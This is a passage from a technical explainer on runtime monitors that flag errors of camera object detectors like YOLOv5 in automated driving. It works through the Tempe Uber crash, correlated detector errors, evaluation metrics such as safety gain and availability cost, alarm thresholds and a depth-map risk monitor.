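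### Unstable classes in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB, the US safety board for transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
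| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between these two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. This left it with no evidence that she was moving, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was. The system reported no faults during the trip.

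A class-change rule would have raised an alarm at least 4.2 seconds before the impact. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was still 74 metres away. Stopping within the system's own braking limits would have taken about 42 metres, so there was time to react. But if harmless objects change class just as often, a car that braked for every change would be unusable, and the crash report doesn't include how often they did.

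After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The changing classifications came mainly from lidar rather than from a camera network like YOLOv5, but a tracker that discards earlier positions when the class changes would have the same weakness with any detector.

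### The pedestrian who never had a box

The lost-object rule needs at least one detection to start a track. If YOLOv5 never detects a pedestrian, its output is consistent because no frame has a box for that pedestrian. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) also notes that trackers cannot repair a missed detection and can only handle known objects better while the detector misses them.

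Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next. This makes long misses more common than they would be if frames were independent. In that case, a detector that missed her in 10% of frames would miss her five times in a row only once in 100,000 cases. When YOLOv5 finally detects her a few metres ahead, the "sudden appearance" alarm shows that something went wrong, but it may be too late to stop.

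False detections can also be consistent over time. A pedestrian on a poster, for example, keeps the same class and moves smoothly through the image as the car drives past. A frozen camera image passes every rule about lost objects and changed classes, but the monitor can catch it by also checking whether the boxes move as expected at the car's speed.

A trained monitor that uses features from several frames doesn't need a bounding box, but the extra frames help only a little. In the LiDAR study by Yatbaz and colleagues, when the monitor had to catch 95% of errors, extending the window from one frame to eight reduced the share of error-free frames it rejected from 83% to 77%. When it had to catch 99%, every version rejected more than 90% of error-free frames.

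### Two detectors that each miss 5%

A second detector can find a pedestrian whom YOLOv5 never detects. Suppose two detectors each miss 500 of 10,000 pedestrians (5%). If their misses are independent, the second misses 5% of the first one's 500, so both miss 25 pedestrians (0.25%). If the second instead misses 40% of those 500, both miss 200 (2%), eight times as many as when the misses are independent.

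The general formula uses the correlation ρ between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two detectors with the same miss rate p,

both miss = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two detectors share 40% of their misses, the correlation between their errors is about 0.37. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured higher correlations for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. These were 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had the same training images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when each had its own. Changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. With a correlation of 0.6, both detectors in the example would miss the same 3.1% of pedestrians.

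Errors coincided almost completely on the images where the two networks were most certain, so agreement between confident networks is weak evidence that they are right. Viewing three-dimensional digits from different directions reduced the correlation between errors more, but did not make them independent. These were toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues stress that their findings don't apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

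They also calculated how correlation between subsystems affects the amount of testing needed. In their most favourable scenario, proving directly that a car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. With two independent subsystems, 52 million would be enough, but with a correlation of only 0.01 the number rises to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as many frames as the direct test. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's proposal for a safety model, avoids more than a billion hours of test driving by assuming that the dangerous errors of its subsystems are approximately independent.

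Errors are likely to be least correlated between sensors that work on different physical principles. In the Tempe crash, lidar detected the woman 5.2 seconds before the impact, while she became visible in the camera recordings only about 2 seconds before it. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. A depth map, which gives the distance to every point in the image, can show an obstacle that YOLOv5 misses because it belongs to none of the detector's classes. A monitor can infer a collision risk from this disagreement.

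Different sensors can still fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives software faults as one cause, since a delay or a frozen frame can corrupt sensor data before the system combines it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) warns that a single model built from camera, radar and lidar may depend on all three, so mud on the camera can weaken the whole result. If the camera instead has its own channel, a monitor can compare the camera's detections with those from radar and lidar.

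The Tempe car had a second braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two commands. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

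### YOLOv5n with six possible partners

N-version object detection uses several different detectors for the same task. Nagao and Machida (2026) tested such systems in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, using 2,000 images per camera from one CARLA town. Their main experiment used five detectors, to which they added YOLOv5n and YOLO11n when they tested all 21 pairs and 35 groups of three.

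They measured how often all detectors in a group were wrong about the same item and how often at least one was wrong. An item is either a real object or a false detection. The table shows the six pairs that include YOLOv5n, averaged over all images. "Keep all" means the system reports every box from either detector, and "keep shared" means it reports only objects found by both.

| Partner of YOLOv5n | Both wrong | At least one wrong | mAP, keep all | mAP, keep shared | mAP of partner alone |
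|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 16% | 25% | 0.496 | 0.462 | 0.522 |
| YOLO11n | 15% | 26% | 0.485 | 0.454 | Not given |
| SSD | 16% | 30% | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.427 |
| RetinaNet | 12% | 25% | 0.561 | 0.477 | 0.588 |
| RT-DETR | 9% | 30% | 0.542 | 0.436 | 0.530 |
| FCOS | 8% | 29% | 0.572 | 0.448 | 0.570 |

The error rates of YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n average about 20%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4% of items. Both are actually wrong on 16%, which means that they share roughly three quarters of their errors. By the same rough estimate, YOLOv5n and FCOS share about 43%, close to the 40% in the earlier calculation.

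Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures complement each other better than detectors with similar ones. Three YOLO models were all wrong on the same 13% of items, while YOLOv5n and FCOS were both wrong on 8%. But SSD, an older detector with a different design, worked no better in a pair than YOLOv8n, partly because SSD makes more errors.

The pairs of detectors found more objects but were not much more accurate. YOLOv5n and FCOS together reached an mAP of 0.572 when the system kept all boxes, compared with 0.570 for FCOS alone. RetinaNet scored higher alone than with YOLOv5n. The combined output includes the false detections of both networks, and the system cannot tell which boxes are correct. Nagao and Machida used only simulated images and did not measure how many alarms a monitor comparing the detectors would raise.

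In one experiment, YOLOv8n ran on five cameras mounted side by side. Keeping the boxes from all five reduced the mAP to 0.387, from 0.522 with one camera. Part of this loss comes from comparing every view with the central camera's labels. If two parallel cameras are 0.6 metres apart, a pedestrian half a metre wide shifts between the images by more than her own width at any distance, so her two boxes don't overlap. A monitor that compares detections from different cameras should first convert the boxes to positions on the road.

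### Reports from other vehicles

All sensors on one car share nearly the same viewpoint, so a parked van can hide a child from every one of them. A car coming the other way may have a clear view. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues (2024), in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, propose a monitor that uses such reports:

1. Vehicles and roadside sensors broadcast lists of the objects they detect, with confidence values for each object's existence, class and measurements.
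2. Connected road users, such as pedestrians with a suitable phone app, can also send their own positions.
3. The monitor matches the reports and combines them into a common model of the scene.
4. It compares each vehicle's list with this model. If a vehicle has missed an object or reported one that isn't there, a fallback system can take over.

If four vehicles and two roadside units all have a clear view of the same pedestrian, YOLOv5's list of detections could be checked against five others. But Castelino and colleagues describe only a concept, which they plan to test in a simulator with artificial misses. They give no figures for detection rates, false alarms or delays.

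Delay is likely to be a serious problem. If a message is 200 milliseconds old, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second has moved a metre since it was sent. The monitor may fail to match the old position with the new one and treat one cyclist as two, which leads to a false alarm. It can predict the movement, but the prediction adds error. Ignoring old messages could discard the only report of a hidden child. Castelino and colleagues also weigh two places for the monitor. A roadside computer would be independent of the vehicle's computer but slower to respond, while a monitor on board could read more of the vehicle's internal data but might compete with the detector for computing time.

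### Deciding which source is wrong

When lidar reports a pedestrian and YOLOv5 does not, one of them is wrong. Which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how often YOLOv5 misses pedestrians that lidar detects, and how often lidar reports pedestrians that don't exist, under the current conditions. Suppose each detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, including 20 that both miss. Lidar detects 30 pedestrians that YOLOv5 misses. If lidar also reports 10 pedestrians that don't exist on the same drives, YOLOv5 is wrong in 30 of 40 such disagreements, or 75%. If heavy spray raises the number of false lidar reports to 300, YOLOv5 is wrong in 30 of 330, or 9%. A developer has to measure these rates on labelled recordings, separately for rain, darkness and distance.

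The monitor also has to check whether both sources could have detected the object. If a pedestrian is outside the camera's view, a missing YOLOv5 box does not count as a disagreement. Earlier frames can help the monitor judge a disagreement. A lidar track that has moved steadily for 20 frames is stronger evidence of a real object than a single reflection. If YOLOv5 had a box at the same place until a moment ago, it has probably stopped detecting a real object.

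A third source allows a majority vote, but two similar detectors can outvote a better one. When Nagao and Machida combined YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and FCOS and kept only objects that at least two of them detected, the mAP was 0.523, below the 0.570 of FCOS alone. Votes should therefore count for less if the sources tend to make the same errors.

Many disagreements between detectors don't need to be resolved. Ferreira and colleagues describe a method by Rabiee and Biswas that compares the driving plans resulting from two sensors instead of their detections. If the car would follow the same path at the same speed with either list of objects, a disagreement about a pedestrian far from the road can be resolved later. If only one list leads to braking, the monitor should treat YOLOv5's output as doubtful even before establishing which source is right.

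## Measuring how much risk a monitor removes

To judge whether a monitor is worth installing, a developer has to count the detector errors it catches and the correct detections it discards. Many published tests instead measure how well the monitor separates ordinary images from unusual ones. This is easier because it requires only two collections of images, with no need to check the detector's output on them.

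### Unusual images and wrong outputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that judging a monitor by how well it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) images can mislead. Suppose a test set has 900 ordinary images and 100 unusual ones, and the detector is wrong on 45 of the ordinary images and 40 of the unusual ones. A perfect OOD monitor rejects exactly the 100 unusual images. Its AUROC for recognising them is 1, but it catches only 40 of the 85 errors, and 60 of its 100 alarms are false.

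The team checked whether this happens with real data. They paired each of three datasets of small images with nine sets of unusual images, which showed unfamiliar classes, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained deliberate attacks. With two classifiers per dataset, this made 54 tests. Because the team knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect OOD monitor. It should do best on unfamiliar classes, where a classifier can't be right. Even there, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%, because the classifiers also made mistakes on ordinary images. On altered and attacked images, it missed more errors and rejected many correct results.

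The point at which an image becomes "unusual" is also unclear. One classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness and 37.9% after a strong one. Any brightness threshold would be arbitrary, whereas anyone with labels can check whether an output is wrong.

The error test and the OOD test can favour different monitors. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues was clearly the most cautious in the error test, catching the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out this way in the OOD test.

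Rejecting unusual images that the detector handles correctly can be a reasonable precaution, because nobody has measured its error rate on such images and a correct result may be luck. But an out-of-distribution (OOD) score doesn't measure how many of the detector's errors the monitor catches. The paper recommends keeping unusual images in the test set and judging the monitor by the detector's errors on them.

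### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

An overlapping team, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for such a test. Each image gets a safety value S, which describes how safe the consequences of the output are, and a mission value M, which describes how well the vehicle gets on with its journey. The measures are averages over n test images:

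safety gain = (1/n) · Σ [ S(detector with monitor) − S(detector alone) ]

residual hazard = (1/n) · Σ [ S(perfect detector) − S(detector with monitor) ]

availability cost = (1/n) · Σ [ M(detector alone) − M(detector with monitor) ]

In the simplest version, S is 0 if the monitor accepts an error and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 if the monitor rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. The formulas then reduce to counting:

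safety gain = rejected errors / all images

residual hazard = accepted errors / all images

availability cost = rejected correct outputs / all images

For the perfect OOD monitor in the example, these values are 0.040, 0.045 and 0.060. The first two always add up to the error rate of the detector alone, here 0.085, so their sum can be used to check published figures.

All three are shares of all images, so they need converting before they can be used to answer practical questions. In this example, a safety gain of 0.040 is 47% of the errors. If the detector were wrong on half of all images, the same gain would be only 8% of the errors.

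### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test three monitors on YOLOv5n, the smallest standard variant. Their detector detects runways in images from landing aircraft, so its error rate doesn't apply to pedestrians or other road users. But the experiment is one of the few to measure both errors caught and correct outputs lost for several kinds of monitor on YOLOv5.

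The team fine-tuned a pretrained YOLOv5n on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 more runways, each showing exactly one runway.

Each image had to pass three monitors in series. ODD rules checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and an image monitor compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images. These two monitors can run before the detector. A box monitor then compared the features behind each detection with those of correct detections from training.

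An image counted as an error if the detector missed a runway or made a false detection. A box had to reach an IoU of 0.7 to be correct, which is stricter than the usual 0.5. At 0.7, a box of exactly the right size can be off to one side by at most 18% of its width, compared with 33% at 0.5. Some of the errors would therefore count as correct detections in other studies.

The last column of this table follows from the published figures:

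| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Justified alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD rules | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image monitor | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD rules and image monitor | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD rules and box monitor | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Image and box monitors | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
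| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

YOLOv5n made errors on 20.2% of the images. Together, the three monitors correctly rejected 9.7% of all images, or about 48% of those with errors. They also wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images, or about 39% of those YOLOv5n got right. In total, they rejected 40.8% of the images, and about one in four of these rejections was justified.

Only about one in four of the three monitors' combined alarms was justified, which is hardly better than chance. The detector is wrong on 20.2% of images, so the same share of random alarms would be justified. Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of images and caught errors on 9.7% of all images, whereas rejecting as many at random would catch errors on 8.2%. The error rate among the images they accepted was still 17.7%. Only the box monitor clearly did better than chance by itself.

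Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, because the gain from a combination nearly matches the sum of the individual gains. For all three together, the sum is 0.127 and the actual gain is 0.097. If each monitor caught its share of the errors independently of the others, the gain would be about 0.102, so the monitors catch different errors only to about the extent that three random monitors would. Dario and colleagues also say that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

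The paper also reports a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781. Every image contains one runway, so this recall means that YOLOv5n missed the runway in 21.9% of images, but the paper counts only 20.2% as errors and doesn't explain the difference. Taken at face value, precision and recall imply about 1,990 reported boxes for 2,212 images, so at least 220 images had no box. Rejecting every image without a box would then give a safety gain of about 0.10 without reducing availability, which is better than all three monitors together. This rule works because the runway should always be in view during an aircraft's final approach. A car can't use it for pedestrians, since most street images without a pedestrian box really contain no pedestrian.

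### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the team damaged the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of strength. They left out the ODD rules because the damage doesn't change the aircraft's position. The table shows six of the fifteen cases, with values given as shares of all images.

| Damage | Detector errors | Caught by image monitor | Wrongly rejected by image monitor | Caught by box monitor | Wrongly rejected by box monitor |
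|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, strong | 61.6% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Under strong noise, the image monitor left no residual hazard, but only because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% that YOLOv5n had handled correctly. A monitor that rejected every image without examining it would have the same safety gain. The image monitor also rejected every image in four other cases.

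Rejecting most results may be the right response to strong noise, when four out of five are wrong. It is much harder to defend in strong fog, where YOLOv5n was still right on 70.7% of the images and the monitor rejected 94% of those correct results. Dario and colleagues consider such losses acceptable because damaged images are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a sensor defect, but less so for fog, since a car may drive through it for an hour.

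The opposite problem occurred with medium frosted blur, which nearly doubled the detector's error rate. The image monitor still accepted most of the errors, apparently because brightness, colour and edges stayed close enough to normal. Only 31% of the monitor's alarms were justified, compared with the 39% that random rejection would give.

The box monitor caught few errors in almost every case. Under strong noise, 82% of the images contained an error, but only 36% of the monitor's alarms were justified, so it mostly rejected images without errors. This is probably because it can check only the boxes that YOLOv5n reports, so most alarms concern images in which YOLOv5n still found something.

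### Errors on frames and accidents on the road

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a task closer to driving. In the CARLA simulator, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and a car with a COCO-trained YOLOv5 should brake. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast falls too low or if the bounding boxes change implausibly between frames. The team ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image damage at different strengths.

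The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and rejected about 9% of the correct frames when results were counted by frame. The safety gain was 0.187, the residual hazard 0.060 and the availability cost 0.065. The results were worse when the safety value depended on collisions and the mission value depended on whether the car was moving. The safety gain and the residual hazard were then both 0.075, and the availability cost was 0.800.

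Without the monitor, about eight of the 53 simulations would have ended in an accident. The monitor prevented about four of these accidents, but the car lost 80% of its driving time. An alarm ended the drive, so a single false alarm in an early frame could eliminate nearly all of the 220 frames. If anything, the accident result overstates the monitor's benefit, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

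Accidents are rarer than errors because many errors are harmless, such as missing a car on the other side of a central barrier. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, examined this difference using YOLOv5x6, a large variant of YOLOv5, on real road images from BDD100K. Their monitor learned groups of conditions, described by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality, and predicted for each group whether the detector would fail. They compared it with three standard classifiers and a random monitor.

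YOLOv5x6 failed on roughly 40% of the images when any missed object counted as an error, but on about 0.5% when only a missed stopped car ahead counted. Under the narrower definition, all five monitors wrongly rejected a larger share of the images, and fewer than 1% of each monitor's alarms were justified. A neural network caught 85% of the dangerous misses but wrongly rejected 77% of all images. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor wrongly rejected only 3.2% but caught none of the dangerous misses. They nevertheless conclude that it can safeguard the detector without hurting availability, which is hard to reconcile with a safety gain of zero.

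These figures are rough. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, since the detector and images are the same, but the sums range from 0.38% to 0.57%. With about 2,300 test images, that is roughly 9 to 13 dangerous misses, which is too few to rank five monitors.

### How the threshold and rare failures interact

Take an invented monitor with an AUROC of 0.86, whose developer has to choose a threshold for the risk score. The scores of correct frames and of errors follow bell curves of the same width, and their means are 1.5 standard deviations apart. The camera records 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, and the detector makes a dangerous error on one frame in 1,000. Four thresholds give these results:

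| Correct frames rejected | Errors caught | False alarms per hour | Justified alarms per hour | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 32,368 | 90 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 59% | 10,789 | 63 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 20% | 1,079 | 22 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 108 | 6 | 5% |

False alarms become rarer further down the table, but the monitor also catches fewer errors. No threshold both keeps false alarms rare and catches many errors, although an AUROC of 0.86 would be considered respectable.

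Even in the last row, 95% of the alarms are false. The reason is the low error rate, as the general formula makes clear. If the detector fails on a share p of the frames, and the monitor rejects a share d of the errors and a share f of the correct frames, then

share of justified alarms = p·d / ( p·d + (1 − p)·f )

For a far better monitor, with d at 95% and f at 1%, 96% of alarms would be justified at the runway detector's error rate of 20.2%. This share falls to 49% at an error rate of 1%, and to 9% at 0.1%. Improving the detector therefore lowers the share of justified alarms even if the monitor stays the same, because there are fewer errors to find and just as many opportunities for false alarms.

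In practice, nobody knows the two curves for the conditions that the vehicle will meet. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied how much this matters in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, using image classifiers and 24 monitors. They set each monitor's threshold using different collections of images, then tested it on ordinary images mixed with one kind of threat, such as blur or an attack. Thresholds worked best when they were set using examples of the same threat. When the threat was unknown, using ordinary images alone worked better than adding examples of many other threats.

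The measure used to choose the threshold can also cause problems. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a common choice, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold that rejected every test image. This can happen if errors are common in the images used for tuning. If 70% of them are errors, rejecting everything has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Dang and colleagues also tried the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct images accepted. Rejecting everything scores 0 on this measure, so it avoids the problem. It still gives the two shares equal weight, which may be inappropriate when missing an error could mean hitting a pedestrian and rejecting a correct image could mean an unnecessary stop.

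### One long alarm or a thousand short ones

A false-alarm rate of 1% means about 1,080 rejected frames per hour if nearly all frames are correct. If every frame were independent, most of these would stand alone, and a new alarm would start about every 3.4 seconds. But neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. If false alarms last three seconds on average, 1,080 frames make only 12 alarms an hour. If all the rejected frames come from one stretch of wet road, they may form a single 36-second alarm.

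The same per-frame false-alarm rate can affect passengers differently depending on how many alarms there are and how long each lasts, so a published rate is of little use without those figures.

Correlation between frames also determines whether it helps to wait for several rejected frames in a row before raising an alarm. If frames were independent, requiring three would leave about one false alarm in nine hours. If false alarms lasted three seconds, the same rule would remove almost none of them and would still delay every justified alarm by 67 milliseconds.

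The crash risk from missed objects depends on whether misses in successive frames are independent. In the scenario that Salvi and colleagues use, the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. They estimate a miss rate of 23% per frame under the accepted conditions. If frames were independent, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be about one in a billion. If the detector missed each car in either every frame or none, the probability would be 23%. Salvi and colleagues don't need to know how misses are correlated, because their safety case assumes that every miss causes a crash. With a stopped car every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and ten frames a second, this assumption implies a crash about every three minutes. It is cautious, but the result is too unrealistic to help anyone choose a monitor.

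### What a test on road data would have to measure

A useful test of a YOLOv5 monitor would evaluate encounters instead of frames. For each pedestrian the car approaches, testers would check whether YOLOv5 detected her while there was still time to stop and, if it didn't, whether the monitor raised an alarm in time. In most studies so far, an alarm half a second before impact would count as a caught error, even if the car could no longer stop.

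Replaying the same recordings with and without the monitor measures the safety gain. Comparing the monitor with one that rejects the same number of frames at random shows how much of that gain comes merely from rejecting many frames. The test should also record how many alarms occur per hour of driving and how long each lasts. The availability lost to each alarm depends on how the vehicle responds.

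Labelling frames is the expensive part of measuring how much risk a monitor removes. Checking only the alarms shows how many are false but doesn't reveal missed failures, so people also have to label a random sample of accepted frames. If one accepted frame in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a sample of 10,000 would include only about ten such frames. The sample should come from many drives, because 10,000 consecutive frames cover less than six minutes and may show only a few pedestrians.

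Stricter claims require many more encounters. If 300 independent test encounters include no dangerous miss without an alarm, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without such a miss. The developer would also have to fix the detector, its confidence threshold and the monitor's threshold before the test, since tuning any of them on the test drives would make the measured rate too low.

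An average over all drives isn't enough either. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and poorly under another. They want the test to include every threat from the safety analysis. For a car, this means separate results for night, rain and dirty lenses, and for groups such as children and construction workers.

No collection of drives can represent conditions that nobody foresaw. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) therefore concludes that developers can't give an absolute figure for how many unforeseen inputs a monitor will detect if it learns only from normal data. They can still measure how often it raises false alarms and compare it with other monitors on the same dataset. Simple checks on known risks are easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of all inputs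 outside the intended scope arise because a vehicle approved for Germany has left the country, and a position check detects 99% of these cases. The check alone therefore detects 49.5% of all inputs outside the intended scope, if the estimate of one half is right.

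## From an alarm to a safe reaction of the vehicle

An alarm makes a car safer only if the car's reaction prevents a collision or makes it less severe. Braking hard for every rejected frame would itself be dangerous. The right reaction depends on what YOLOv5 may have missed, where it is and how much time is left, and a "reject" signal alone provides none of this information.

### The same miss at different distances

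Suppose that YOLOv5 overlooks someone at first and detects them only at a distance d. If another 0.4 seconds pass before the brakes take hold, a car travelling at speed v needs this deceleration to stop in time:

a = v² / ( 2 · (d − 0.4 · v) )

| Road user | Speed of the car | Distance | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian standing in the lane | 50 km/h | 15 m | 10.2 m/s² |
| Pedestrian standing in the lane | 50 km/h | 30 m | 3.9 m/s² |
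| Pedestrian standing in the lane | 50 km/h | 80 m | 1.3 m/s² |
| Pedestrian standing in the lane | 30 km/h | 15 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| Cyclist riding ahead at 18 km/h | 50 km/h | 15 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| Pedestrian walking away on the pavement | 50 km/h | 15 m | None |

For the cyclist, v is the difference between the two speeds, because the car only has to slow down to the cyclist's pace.

A car can brake at about 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. Braking therefore can't save the pedestrian in the first row, but at 30 km/h moderate braking would be enough. If YOLOv5 misses the pedestrian at 80 metres, it could go on missing her for 4.5 seconds, or about 135 frames, before even full braking on a dry road would be too late.

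The kind of road user also matters. A collision at 30 km/h may only dent a parked car, but it can kill a pedestrian. A child on the pavement can turn and run into the road, so the case in the last row is harmless only while the pedestrian keeps walking away.

The planning software can do this calculation for every object on its list. For a pedestrian whom YOLOv5 didn't report, the software has no distance or path, so the monitor has to get both from another source.

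### Inferring collision risk from a depth map

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FuzzRisk*, take the missing distances from the same camera image. Their monitor checks PGD, a detector that estimates three-dimensional boxes from a single camera, against objects from a depth map. A second network, ZoeDepth, estimates the distance D for each pixel of this map. The monitor then works in four steps:

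1. Replace D with 1/D, which makes near objects stand out. A step from 5 to 6 metres changes 1/D by 0.033, and a step from 20 to 21 metres changes it by only 0.002.
2. Subtract the average of these maps over the training images. This removes the road surface directly in front of the car, which is always near.
3. Find abrupt changes with an edge filter, join neighbouring edge pixels into outlines and draw a box around each. The smallest depth inside the box is the object's distance.
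4. Pair these objects with PGD's boxes and measure how well each pair agrees.

The monitor uses two measures of agreement. One is the IoU of the two boxes in the image, and the other is the relative depth discrepancy:

RDD = min( 1, (distance from PGD − distance from the depth map) / distance from the depth map )

If PGD places a pedestrian at 11 metres and the depth map places her at 10, the discrepancy is 0.1. An object that matches none of PGD's boxes gets the worst values, an IoU of 0 and a discrepancy of 1. The monitor averages both measures over all objects it finds in the depth map.

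Fuzzy rules turn the two averages into a risk. In fuzzy logic, a value can belong partly to a category. Take a frame with two people, one with an IoU of 0.6 and a discrepancy of 0.1, and one whom PGD missed, who counts as an IoU of 0 and a discrepancy of 1. The average IoU is 0.30 and the average discrepancy is 0.55. Suppose a discrepancy starts to count as "high" at 0.2 and counts fully from 0.9 (these limits are invented). Then 0.55 is high to a degree of (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.5. One of the team's handcrafted rules is that a high discrepancy means a high risk, so "high risk" also applies to a degree of 0.5. The monitor evaluates the other rules in the same way and takes the centre of the combined result as the risk, a number between 0 and 1.

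For the final version, an optimisation algorithm changed some of these rules to fit labelled data. The target risk was one minus the score from an earlier safety measure, which had matched collision rates in simulations. For each real object, this measure multiplies the share of the object that the detector's box covers by the ratio of the true distance to the predicted distance, with the ratio capped at 1. If a box covers 80% of a pedestrian and places her at 12.5 metres instead of 10, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the target risk is 0.36. A missed pedestrian has a target risk of 1.

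The learned rules assign less risk than the handcrafted ones when both the IoU and the discrepancy are high. Liao and colleagues explain that the car would steer away from an object whose direction it knows, even if its distance estimate is wrong. This explanation is doubtful for a pedestrian straight ahead, since a car that overestimates her distance will brake too late.

The team tested the monitor on 110 scenes with dense traffic from the nuScenes dataset and added artificial noise, rain or snow to some of them. The table shows how many of the objects that PGD missed turned up in the depth map:

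| Condition | Real objects | Missed by PGD | Of these, found in the depth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,459 | 1,279 | 382 (30%) |
| Gaussian noise | 1,749 | 1,381 | 651 (47%) |
| Rain | 1,536 | 922 | 376 (41%) |
| Snow | 1,572 | 1,211 | 423 (35%) |
| Night | 1,290 | 495 | 149 (30%) |

For a sixth condition, scenes with rare objects, the paper gives a total of 2,129 objects, but its counts of detected and missed objects add up to 2,211.

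In one example, PGD kept missing a person in a wheelchair, and the monitor reported a high risk based on the depth map. In another frame, PGD missed several objects, but they were far away and the risk correctly stayed low. However, more than half of the objects that PGD missed were also missing from the depth map. At night, the map contained only 19% of the objects that PGD had detected correctly, so the monitor had little to compare PGD's detections with.

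For objects within 20 metres, the team also calculated both measures from the hand-drawn labels. These values correlated with those from the depth map at 0.65 for the IoU and 0.72 for the discrepancy. The depth map is therefore a usable but rough substitute for labels.

Averaging the discrepancy over the frame weakens the monitor on busy streets. If PGD misses the only pedestrian in view, the average is 1. If it misses one pedestrian but places four others correctly, the average is 0.2, although the missed pedestrian is in the same danger.

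Liao and colleagues also let the monitor slow down a simulated car driving to a parking space whenever the risk exceeded 0.5. In one run, it kept the car from hitting a cow, an animal absent from the detector's training data. The car avoided more than 80% of collisions, but Liao and colleagues don't report the number of runs or how often the car braked unnecessarily.

A developer could use the method with YOLOv5 to help detect pedestrians for whom YOLOv5 outputs no box, which SMIRK's monitor can't do. But YOLOv5 doesn't output distances. The developer would have to estimate them from the height of each box, which fails for half-hidden people, or compare only the boxes and leave out the depth discrepancy. Both networks would also depend on the same camera, so mud on the lens could make them fail at the same time.

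### The distance covered before the brakes act

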